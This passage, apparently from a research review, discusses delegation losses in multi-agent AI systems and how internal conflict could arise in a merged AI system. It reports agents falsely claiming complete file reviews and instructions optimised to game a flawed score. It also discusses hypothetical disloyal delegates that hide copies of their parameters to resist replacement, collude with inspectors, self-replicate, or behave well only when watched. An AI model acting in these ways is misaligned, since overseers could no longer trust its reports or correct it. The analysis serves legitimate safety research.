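Delegation did not improve accuracy on older facts and lowered it by about ten points on recent ones. The largest drop was for GPT-5 on recent growth rates, where a single agent got 89% right, an orchestrator that could choose whether to delegate got 43%, and one that had to delegate got 35%.

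Both orchestrators and subagents made errors in these runs. One orchestrator needed the release year of *The Calamity Club*, a recent novel it did not know, and told its subagent to look for a film of that name. Another told a subagent to take a growth rate from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. A third orchestrator received the correct year for a book, 2016, but rejected it because it misremembered the year as 2022.

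None of these agents had anything to gain from the mistake, so the losses are transmission errors. They also qualify Dai's argument that copies with the same values can ask each other and get an honest answer. The subagent that failed to open the website did not lie, but its orchestrator did not know there was anything to ask about. When Stojanovska and colleagues instructed subagents to report failed searches, accuracy improved only a little.

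Better models may write better briefs than the old ones in these tests, but greater ability does not guarantee a more faithful brief. Sol, a much newer model, left out users' limits more often than the far weaker Nano.

### Weak delegates and stuck delegates

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) found that subagents running on the same model as their orchestrator barely changed error rates, while weaker subagents raised them.

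In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a list of fourteen failure modes of such systems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) summarizes the list's three groups as problems of specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of the result. "Misalignment" here means that agents fail to coordinate, for example by ignoring what another agent has told them, not that their goals conflict. None of the three groups is about slack. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that theorists described much the same coordination problems decades before language models existed.

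*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines how failures developed in 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question over multiple rounds, in some set-ups under a hierarchy. A first mistake was rarely decisive, since 91% of a sample of successful debates also contained errors. Failed debates differed mainly in what happened afterwards. The group stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of failed debates, compared with 8% of successful ones. Many agents gave up a correct minority answer soon after first seeing the others' views.

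Giving the agents access to evidence significantly reduced the failure rate, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, but increasing the group from three agents to seven did not. Single-model groups had fewer communication problems than mixed groups but more often failed to correct their mistakes, as one would expect of copies that share blind spots.

In *Agent Mesh*, Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak (2026) describe 147 incidents on a commercial platform whose agents write, test and repair software. They found that delegates usually failed by getting stuck, and seldom by producing an error message. One agent made the same request 54 times in eleven minutes, until a person stopped it. Every request succeeded, so an alarm that counted errors could not have gone off.

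Some of the platform's worst losses came from its own monitoring. Its developers added a check to stop delegates that were not making progress, but for one type of repair the check read a value that could never change. It therefore marked those repairs as stuck in the third round, however well they were going, and in one run the number of working components fell from six to three. In another incident, the platform flagged five components as faulty when only two were, and the agents sent to repair the other three broke working code. Shaikh and colleagues counted twelve incidents in which a check blocked correct work. The most wasteful used 107 of an agent's turns without a single accepted change.

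These were monitoring costs in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and the platform incurred them even though no delegate was disloyal. A merged system that watched its delegates closely could lose more through faulty checks than through slack. The evidence comes from a single platform, whose builders also diagnosed the incidents, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

### Reports of work that nobody did

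A principal that cannot watch the work depends on the delegate's report. Smyth and colleagues measured how far such reports can be trusted when the principal is a user. They set five realistic jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service or a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and asked agents to review all the files and explain what they had covered. The files fitted into every model's context, so each job was feasible. The study included 1,140 runs across twelve models.

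The researchers compared each report with the complete record of the agent's actions. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent or one of its subagents. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs. In about two thirds of the misleading reports, the agent claimed a complete review, and in the rest it did not mention the gap.

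An agent's report that it had read every file was weak evidence that it had. Agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409, so at most 47% of such reports were true. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that made false claims missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues told some agents to delegate substantial parts of the work to subagents and others to do everything themselves. Using subagents increased the share of files that at least one agent read, but it did not make the reports more honest. A large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

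These false reports are harder to classify than lost briefs. When one agent does all the reading, no information is lost between agents, because the list of files it opened is in its own context. The agent may lose track of a long job, which would be a failure of ability. Or its training may have rewarded reports that looked complete, so that it now aims to appear successful rather than to do what its principal wants. Smyth and colleagues cite other researchers who hold this second view, but define overclaiming in a way that doesn't require inferring intent.

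Differences between the models somewhat favour the training explanation. Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and was never silent about it. Sol admitted it in 3 of 59. Both are strong models, so it seems unlikely that one forgets so much more often than the other.

With subagents, both causes can operate in the same job. For example, a subagent may claim to have read a file it never opened, and the orchestrator, which sees only the answer, may repeat the claim in good faith. The orchestrator's mistake is a transmission error, but the subagent's may be slack. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

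As in the worked example of hidden action, a log is useful only if the delegate cannot fake it. An agent can write its final message without opening a file. A record of actions that the surrounding program keeps automatically is much harder to fake, and Smyth and colleagues could use that record to check coverage without asking the agent anything.

### Paying to help another agent

Agency theory predicts that an agent will put too little effort into work that mainly benefits someone else. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this on language models with a two-player game. Each agent chooses among several options whose values it can see, but one of its options is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which.

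1. Each agent either answers an easy question of its own, for a reward of 0.35, or gives up that reward and pays 0.10 to look up the unsafe option in the other agent's case.
2. An agent that has looked it up can post a warning, which does not show who wrote it.
3. Each agent chooses an option and earns 0.15 if its choice is the best safe one. If both choose correctly, each earns a further 0.50.

The table shows what an agent earns if warnings are accurate and the agents heed them.

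| | Other agent looks up | Other agent answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent looks up | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers its own question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents do best if both look up. But an agent that looks up alone loses money, so a self-interested agent should look up only if it is at least 90% sure the other will too. Holmström's team problem has the same source, since each agent bears the full burden of its effort but receives only part of the benefit.

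To measure the incentive by itself, Malenfant scripted the other agent so that it always looked up, and then varied the cost and the tested agent's share of the joint reward. The joint reward is 1 in all. An agent with a share α gains α by looking up, and gives up the cost *k* and the 0.35 it could have earned. Self-interest therefore recommends looking up only if

α ≥ 0.35 + *k*.

At a cost of 0.10, an agent gains by looking up only if its share is above 0.45. An agent with a share of 0.40 would lose 0.05 by looking up, even though the pair would gain 1 and give up only 0.45.

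Each model made 3,015 decisions. For each of nine costs, Malenfant estimated the share at which a model looked up half the time and compared it with the formula. Three models stayed close to the boundary: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, a large NVIDIA model that anyone can download.

| Model | Average distance from the predicted share | Looks up at a loss of 0.05 | Looks up when it breaks even | Looks up at a gain of 0.05 |
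|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.013 | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.024 | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.030 | 15% | 100% | 100% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts for a self-interested agent. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 looked up more than half the time at every setting, so they had no boundary to measure. Muse did so more often when its share was larger, but Fable's rate hardly changed with its share.

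Fable helped in 97.9% of the decisions in which helping would lower its own payoff, and Opus in 46.3%. Both answered every separate question about the payoffs correctly, so neither had miscalculated. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and said that preventing the other agent's unsafe choice mattered more, although these reasons may not be what produced their choices.

Oddly, Opus paid in 46.3% of all the decisions with a loss, but in only 15% of those where the loss was smallest. An agent that consistently weighed its own loss against the other agent's gain should have paid least often when its share was lowest and its loss greatest. Opus may have calculated closely when the payoffs were nearly equal and followed a general rule about safety when they were not, but the experiment was not designed to show this.

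The scripted partner also affected the results. A single test with it would have made Fable look generous and Sol selfish. When the models played the full game without it, Fable looked up in only 26.7% of cases at a cost of 0.10 and 5.6% at a cost of 0.15, and no pair ever earned the joint reward. Sol looked up more often without the scripted partner. At costs between 0.15 and 0.30, the pair is better off if both look up, but each model could gain by leaving the lookup to the other. Sol still looked up in 70% to 80% of cases in most of this range, and its lookups fell to nearly zero only at 0.40.

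Larger groups did worse because the joint reward requires every agent to choose correctly. In groups of ten, Sol still looked up 96% of the time, and the group succeeded in 68.9% of games, about what ten independent agents with 96% accuracy would achieve. Opus looked up 90% of the time in pairs but only 14.7% in groups of ten, and its groups of six or more never succeeded. A merged system that split a job among many delegates and rewarded only complete success could also do worse as the number of delegates grew.

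Malenfant also let a program rewrite each model's instructions over many rounds, guided only by the score. Muse's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its use of lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In Malenfant's original game, the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. The new instructions exploited this pattern by directing the agents to avoid the top option and take the next one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and safety, and to zero when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one.

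The delegates had learned to do well on a measure that left out part of what the principal wanted, like the schools that were rewarded for test scores. A principal that saw only the first result would have thought they had learned to warn each other. The flawed measure was enough to cause this, even if the delegates had no aims of their own. Malenfant largely corrected the problem by training on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, and by giving credit for a lookup only if it improved the result in every case in the set. Muse and Opus then did the lookup every time and succeeded in all three versions of the game.

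The agents in this game were equals, and the experimenter assigned their payoffs. So the results show that several models will accurately follow an assigned private payoff, even when this hurts the group, but not that they have private payoffs of their own. This suggests that a merged system should avoid giving its delegates private rewards. A delegate that counted the whole joint reward as its own would look up at any cost below 0.65.

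### How much of this is slack

Little of the measured loss is slack in the strict sense. Distorted briefs, unreported search failures, abandoned correct answers and stuck repairs would all happen even if delegates wanted exactly what their principal wanted. Slack may explain why some workers exceed limits stated in their briefs and why some agents claim to have finished work they did not do. In August 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported a more serious case, in which one developer's agents coordinated with one another outside their instructions.

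In each of the measured cases, the agent seems to favor finishing a task, or appearing to have finished it, more than its principal would like. Training that rewards completed tasks could produce this tendency without anyone intending it. It is much narrower than the rival goals in most arguments about merged systems, since an agent that exaggerates its file review has no plan beyond the review. This tendency would still harm the merged system, and the harm could grow if the system rewarded its subagents for results it could not check.

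The comparison with human firms is also imperfect because today's agents answer to the company that trained them, the business that deploys them and the user, who may want different things. An agent that refuses or oversteps may be following one of them. A merged system with a single agreed goal would avoid this confusion, but it could not rely on the companies' training to have given its subagents the right goal.

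Losses from weak ability should shrink as systems become more capable. Losses from poor briefs might shrink too, but Sol's record with users' limits shows that improving the model does not always reduce them. Slack could grow or shrink. In Malenfant's game, the frontier models Muse and Fable followed their private payoffs less closely than the freely available Nemotron did, so training seems to matter at least as much as ability.

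The studies are weakest as evidence about a delegate that hides its aims. Researchers found overstepping and false reports because the records of the agents' actions plainly showed them. A far more capable delegate with a different goal might behave well whenever it expected somebody to read the record, and it would then get the same results as a loyal one in all of these tests.

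## When slack turns into internal conflict

A merger ends the conflict between the systems that formed it, but the merged system may then run thousands of subagents, each of which loses or diverts a little of what the merged system intended. If those small losses can grow into open conflict, the merger has only moved the conflict inside one system.

### Losses along a chain of command

Suppose each handoff loses a share *e* of the original intent and nothing restores it. After *k* handoffs, the total loss is

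1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A loss of 3% per handoff compounds to 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten. Real losses are less evenly spread across handoffs. In the office-task experiments with language models, for example, most of the limits that were lost were lost at the first handoff.

Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) used the same formula to explain why firms stop growing. It defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If this fraction is *a* at every level, a firm with *n* levels carries out *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup> of what its top manager intends.

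According to *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), Williamson gave two reasons for control loss. The first is that messages change as people pass them on. In one of the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's examples, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and ended up with a recognizable cat. The second is that an executive who adds a level has less attention for each part of the firm, so reports and orders both lose detail. Williamson stressed that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims, and that differing aims make it worse.

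In the following example, every manager supervises ten people, everyone is paid 50, and production workers each produce output worth 100 if the top manager's intentions reach them intact. Each handoff loses 10%.

| Levels | Production workers | Value of output | Total pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 72,900 | 55,550 | 17,350 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 656,100 | 555,550 | 100,550 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 5,904,900 | 5,555,550 | 349,350 |
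| 7 | 1,000,000 | 53,144,100 | 55,555,550 | −2,411,450 |

This firm should stop at six levels. Canbäck notes in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* that when he did his research, no American company had more than ten levels or a million employees. But if each handoff lost only 3%, the best size for this firm would be 20 levels and 10<sup>19</sup> production workers. A merged system with accurate handoffs would run out of jobs long before it reached that limit.

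It could also shorten the chain. If each part directs ten others, an order reaches a million delegates in six handoffs and loses 16.7%. If each part can direct a thousand, the order needs only two handoffs and loses 5.9%.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reach a gloomier conclusion by adding time to the model. In their simulation, a boss gives orders to a perfectly honest worker and asks him for information, but each message gets slightly garbled. A boss with worse information asks worse questions, so the next answers are worse too. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. The other two runs also collapsed when extended.

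Control collapsed only when the researchers assumed that poor questions do disproportionate damage to the worker's answers. When answer quality fell in proportion to question quality, control varied but never collapsed. The researchers say the model proves nothing, but they consider it plausible enough to conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable.

### Voting among copies

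Both models assume that an instruction garbled at one level never comes right again further down. People who pass on a message by word of mouth can seldom repair it, but a computer can. Suppose the merged system sends three copies of an order, and the receiver accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. If each copy has a 3% chance of corruption, independent of the others, the chance that most of them are corrupted is

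3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.26%.

The table shows what happens if the receiver takes a vote at every handoff.

| Copies | Chance of a corrupted majority at one handoff | Chance over ten handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.026% | 0.26% |
| 7 | 0.0026% | 0.026% |

In 1980 the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that firms could in principle grow without limit and lose no efficiency, partly because monitoring can correct errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because no copy can be more faithful than its original. They are right about a single copy, but voting among several copies with different errors can recover what each has lost. Voting cannot help with Williamson's other cause, because it cannot restore a detail that a summary left out.

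Voting is also much less effective if the copies share flaws. Suppose that each copy has a 3% chance of corruption, but one percentage point of that comes from a fault in the original, which all the copies share, and the other two arise independently in each copy. The chance of a corrupted majority among three copies is then about 1.1%, more than four times what it would be if all the corruption were independent, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 1%. If the merged system asks three copies of the faulty specialist described earlier, which gives the first founder's aim too little weight, all three will vote for the forest.

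A disloyal delegate also chooses when to be wrong. If it can predict how the others will vote, it can vote dishonestly only when that would win, and honestly otherwise. The arithmetic above assumes random errors, so it is of little use for such a delegate.

### Why a large firm cannot do everything

Control loss is one explanation for limits on the size of firms, and Williamson later emphasized another. In a 1985 chapter, now available as *The limits of firms* (2014), he asked why a large firm cannot do everything that many small firms can do, and more. A car maker could buy its supplier, tell the supplier's manager to carry on as before, and intervene only when that helped, for instance so that the two could share a parking lot. Williamson called this selective intervention.

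If a firm could intervene selectively, every project in it would be at least as profitable as it would be alone (Klein 2006, *Another Cost of Selective Intervention*). By Williamson's argument, a single firm would then run the whole economy (Foss 2006, *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*). Dai predicted much the same for copies of one AGI, so whatever stops firms from growing that large might also limit a merged system.

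*Solving the “Selective Intervention” Puzzle* (Crémer, 2010) compares the answers from Williamson and other economists, including Grossman and Hart, Riordan, Milgrom and Roberts, and Crémer himself.

| Answer | Why selective intervention fails in a firm | When it would affect a merged system |
|---|---|---|
| Williamson | The owner cannot make a binding promise to stay out, so managers expect it to take their gains and try less hard | If delegates work for gains of their own |
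| Grossman and Hart | The owner controls the assets in any situation the contract leaves open, which changes what each side invests beforehand | If delegates can bargain over assets |
| Riordan | The owner controls the accounts and will understate good results to avoid paying large rewards | If delegates work for rewards |
| Milgrom and Roberts | Staff spend effort on influencing the centre, because the centre will want to act on what it hears | If delegates' aims differ from the system's |
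| Crémer | An owner who can see directly that a manager is good will excuse a bad result, so the manager has less to prove | If delegates work hard in order to look good |

Crémer finds that in all of these answers the owner can still intervene after the contract is signed and cannot commit to leaving the managers alone. He adds that a benevolent owner would not solve the problem, since even well-meant intervention changes how hard people work. Delegates that share the merged system's goal would solve it, because they would work thoroughly without any promise and would have no reason to lobby.

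The puzzle therefore returns only to the extent that the merged system already has slack. Other explanations apply even when the delegates are loyal. In *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, Klein (2010) favours the economist Ludwig von Mises's argument that a firm needs outside market prices to calculate. A merged system that owned everything would face the same problem.

When delegates are not loyal, a merged system may be better than an owner at keeping promises, because it could write a rule into its own program and let its delegates read it. Crémer describes a model by Fahad Khalil in which a contract gives the principal the right to audit but cannot force it to do so. In the worked example, checking about 1.2% of jobs was enough to deter skimping if the penalty was large. But if the threat works, every check finds honest work, so the principal is tempted to stop checking. A delegate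 that foresees this will skimp. The merged system could avoid the problem by leaving the checks to a small program that picks jobs at random and that the system cannot switch off.

Commitments not to intervene have drawbacks, however. Foss's essay *More on Selective Intervention* reports that good headquarters typically pass up chances to create value, because such a commitment has to hold even when intervening would help. Foss also found that intervention from the top made it hard for the hearing-aid maker Oticon to sustain an experiment with a very flat organization. He suggests that distance can help, since managers who know less about a unit find it harder to meddle. By the same logic, a merged system on Earth could credibly promise not to interfere in a ten-minute drilling decision on Mars. But a promise never to interfere at all would also protect a disloyal subagent.

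### From waste to conflict

Suppose 100 delegates each divert 3% of their time to an aim of their own. If the aims are all different, each gets 3% of one delegate's time. If they are all the same, that aim gets the equivalent of three full-time delegates. The merged system loses the same amount of work either way, but in the second case it contains something like a small rival.

Slack is still only waste as long as the merged system can retrain or replace a delegate when it discovers the loss. It becomes conflict when delegates can make the correction fail, or make it so expensive that the system gives up. Four things help them do this:

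- They hold resources. The East India Company could tolerate its servants' private trade until military victory gave them the power to help start a war.
- They resist replacement. A delegate might hide a spare copy of its parameters or make itself the only one that knows how to run a reactor.
- They coordinate with one another. An inspector can catch one dishonest delegate, but not if the inspector is in league with it.
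- They copy themselves. A fault in one delegate then becomes a fault in many, without any decision by the merged system.

None of these is harmful in a loyal subagent. A subagent at Proxima Centauri needs resources, and probably copies, to do its job. They become dangerous when the subagent's aim differs from the merged system's.

Suppose a delegate that runs a power station diverts 5 units of value a year, and replacing it would use up 20 units. If the merged system plans to use the station for more than four years, it should replace the delegate. But if the delegate could wreck the station before losing control, destroying another 200 units, replacement would be worthwhile only over more than 44 years of use. For a shorter period, the system would do better to let the delegate keep its 5 units a year or to offer it a deal. The two would then be bargaining, which the founders had merged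 to avoid.

Handoff losses alone cannot cause internal conflict, however many there are. A chain that loses 26% of every order gets less done, but no subagent acts to protect the loss. A single delegate with all four advantages could be dangerous even in a system that otherwise has almost no slack.

### Selection among the parts

The fourth advantage deserves the most attention because it can make a rare fault common. If one delegate in a million copies itself once a day and the others do not, the copies will outnumber the rest after about 20 days. The merged system's own selection could do the same more slowly. Suppose it regularly copies the delegates with the best measured results, and a hidden aim improves those results by 1%. Delegates with that aim would grow from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 rounds.

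Nick Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* warns that unchecked evolution among future minds might gradually eliminate everything people value, because the minds that spread fastest need not be the ones worth having. A singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could prevent this. A merged system that had absorbed all its rivals would be a singleton. Bostrom suggests that it would also have to change "the fitness function for its internal ecology of agents", so that threatening its constitution does not help an agent spread.

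A merged system could apply this by keeping sole control over copying and by considering more than measured output when choosing which delegates to copy. It would also have to find unauthorized copies quickly. If each one makes 0.9 further copies on average before the system finds and deletes it, an outbreak that starts with one delegate will die out after about ten copies in all. If each makes 1.1, the outbreak can grow without limit. The merged system therefore only needs to catch enough copies to keep the average below one.

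Having no rivals makes this harder in one respect. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* points out that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform. Nothing outside a singleton would correct it in these ways. Competition between groups can also discipline their members. Shulman argued that selection among groups of related emulations would favour those whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Once only one group remains, selection acts only among its own members.

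Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it, so that one could reveal another's mistakes. In a merged system, such variety would make voting more reliable but also bring back some disagreement about aims. Bostrom also notes that extra layers of bureaucracy would substantially burden some kinds of singleton, and by Williamson's formula each added layer loses more of the intent.

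### Cancer and worker policing

An animal's body is a natural comparison for a system of copies because its cells start with nearly identical genes. Cells make errors when they divide, and an error that lets a cell divide more often gives it more descendants. Over many divisions, this can produce a cancer. Many tumours have all four advantages listed above. They cause the body to grow blood vessels that bring them nutrients, ignore signals that would make a healthy cell die, exchange signals with neighbouring cells, and multiply.

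Bodies nevertheless control most faults. Cells with damaged genes often stop dividing or destroy themselves, and immune cells kill many of the others. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person but is less likely to die of cancer, possibly because it has about 20 copies of a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die. So a larger system need not have more internal conflict if its safeguards also improve.

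Honeybee colonies show that parts with different interests can keep each other in check. Workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. On the scale biologists use, a mother's relatedness to her son is 0.5. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to a son of the queen, and 0.15 on average to a son of another worker.

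| Male | Relatedness to the worker |
|---|---|
| Her own son | 0.5 |
| The queen's son | 0.25 |
| Another worker's son, on average | 0.15 |

Selection therefore favours workers that lay their own eggs, but it also favours workers that eat other workers' eggs, because this leaves more room for the queen's sons. The second behaviour, called worker policing, is so effective that only about one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son.

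This works even if no bee is loyal. A merged system might similarly use delegates with different private aims to inspect each other, if each preferred the merged system's goal to the other delegates' aims. The arrangement breaks down if the inspectors are too much alike. If the queen had mated with only one male, a worker's relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375, higher than to the queen's son, and workers would gain by leaving each other's eggs alone. Comparisons between species broadly support this prediction. For a merged system, it means that identical copies of a disloyal delegate would be the worst choice for inspecting each other.

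Policing can also fail. In southern Africa, Cape honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into females almost genetically identical to themselves. Since about 1990, one such lineage has spread among beekeepers' colonies of another subspecies. Its eggs escape the policing that destroys other workers' eggs. The clones do little work, and the colonies they invade eventually die.

Comparisons with cancer understate the risk in some ways and overstate it in others. A tumour cell cannot anticipate the immune system, whereas a capable subagent could study the checks and plan around them. Almost every cancer also dies with its host, so the next one has to start from nothing, but a disloyal lineage inside a lasting merged system would not have to start over. On the other hand, cells copy themselves imperfectly, while a merged system could copy its delegates without error, store the originals, and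 delete every copy that differs from them.

### Goals kept by error correction

Some researchers expect a merged system to be able to do this for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those values competently for at least millions and plausibly trillions of years.

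They start from the fact that a computer can store a goal as digits. Physical damage occasionally changes a few digits, but error correction repairs them, and copies in different places protect against a larger accident. They think institutions built this way could easily become so stable that only worldwide catastrophes or intelligent action could interrupt them.

If a merged system keeps five copies of its goal, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of corruption in any year, and repairs them annually by majority vote, the chance that three or more fail in the same year is about 10<sup>−17</sup>. Over a trillion years, the chance of losing the goal is about one in 100,000. Human organizations can't preserve their goals this reliably, because their traditions pass through people who forget, reinterpret and die.

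As with any vote, the calculation fails if a single cause can corrupt several copies. If an event that corrupted all five copies in the same way had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, it would almost certainly happen within a trillion years. Keeping the copies around different stars would protect them from most physical accidents, but not from a mistake in a software update that all of them accepted.

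Delegates that learn are a harder case. A neural network's goals and skills share parameters, so freezing its goal exactly would also freeze its skills. If the goal were stored in a separate file, the merged system could protect that file and let everything else change. Shulman has acknowledged in online discussion that error-correcting codes do not cover every change that could come from learning. The codes are meant to keep the original programs available for eons so that those programs can evaluate later changes. How well this works depends on whether the original programs can still judge their descendants.

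The merged system could avoid the difficulty by sending out delegates that cannot change. They would keep their instructions in permanent memory, erase everything else at regular intervals, and shut down if their stored copies disagreed. Cancer and drift would be very unlikely, but the delegates would lose local knowledge at every reset, as Shulman's short-lived copies would. The merged system might accept this if it thought losing control would be far worse than working inefficiently, and it could restrict only the delegates that hold the most resources.

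The exception for intelligent action matters most here because a group of disloyal delegates, unlike random damage, could find the weakest copy and time its attack. Error correction only stores a goal, so Finnveden and colleagues' argument also requires institutions that can prevent rebellion. If a disloyal group gained control of the storage, error correction would protect the group's goal just as reliably.
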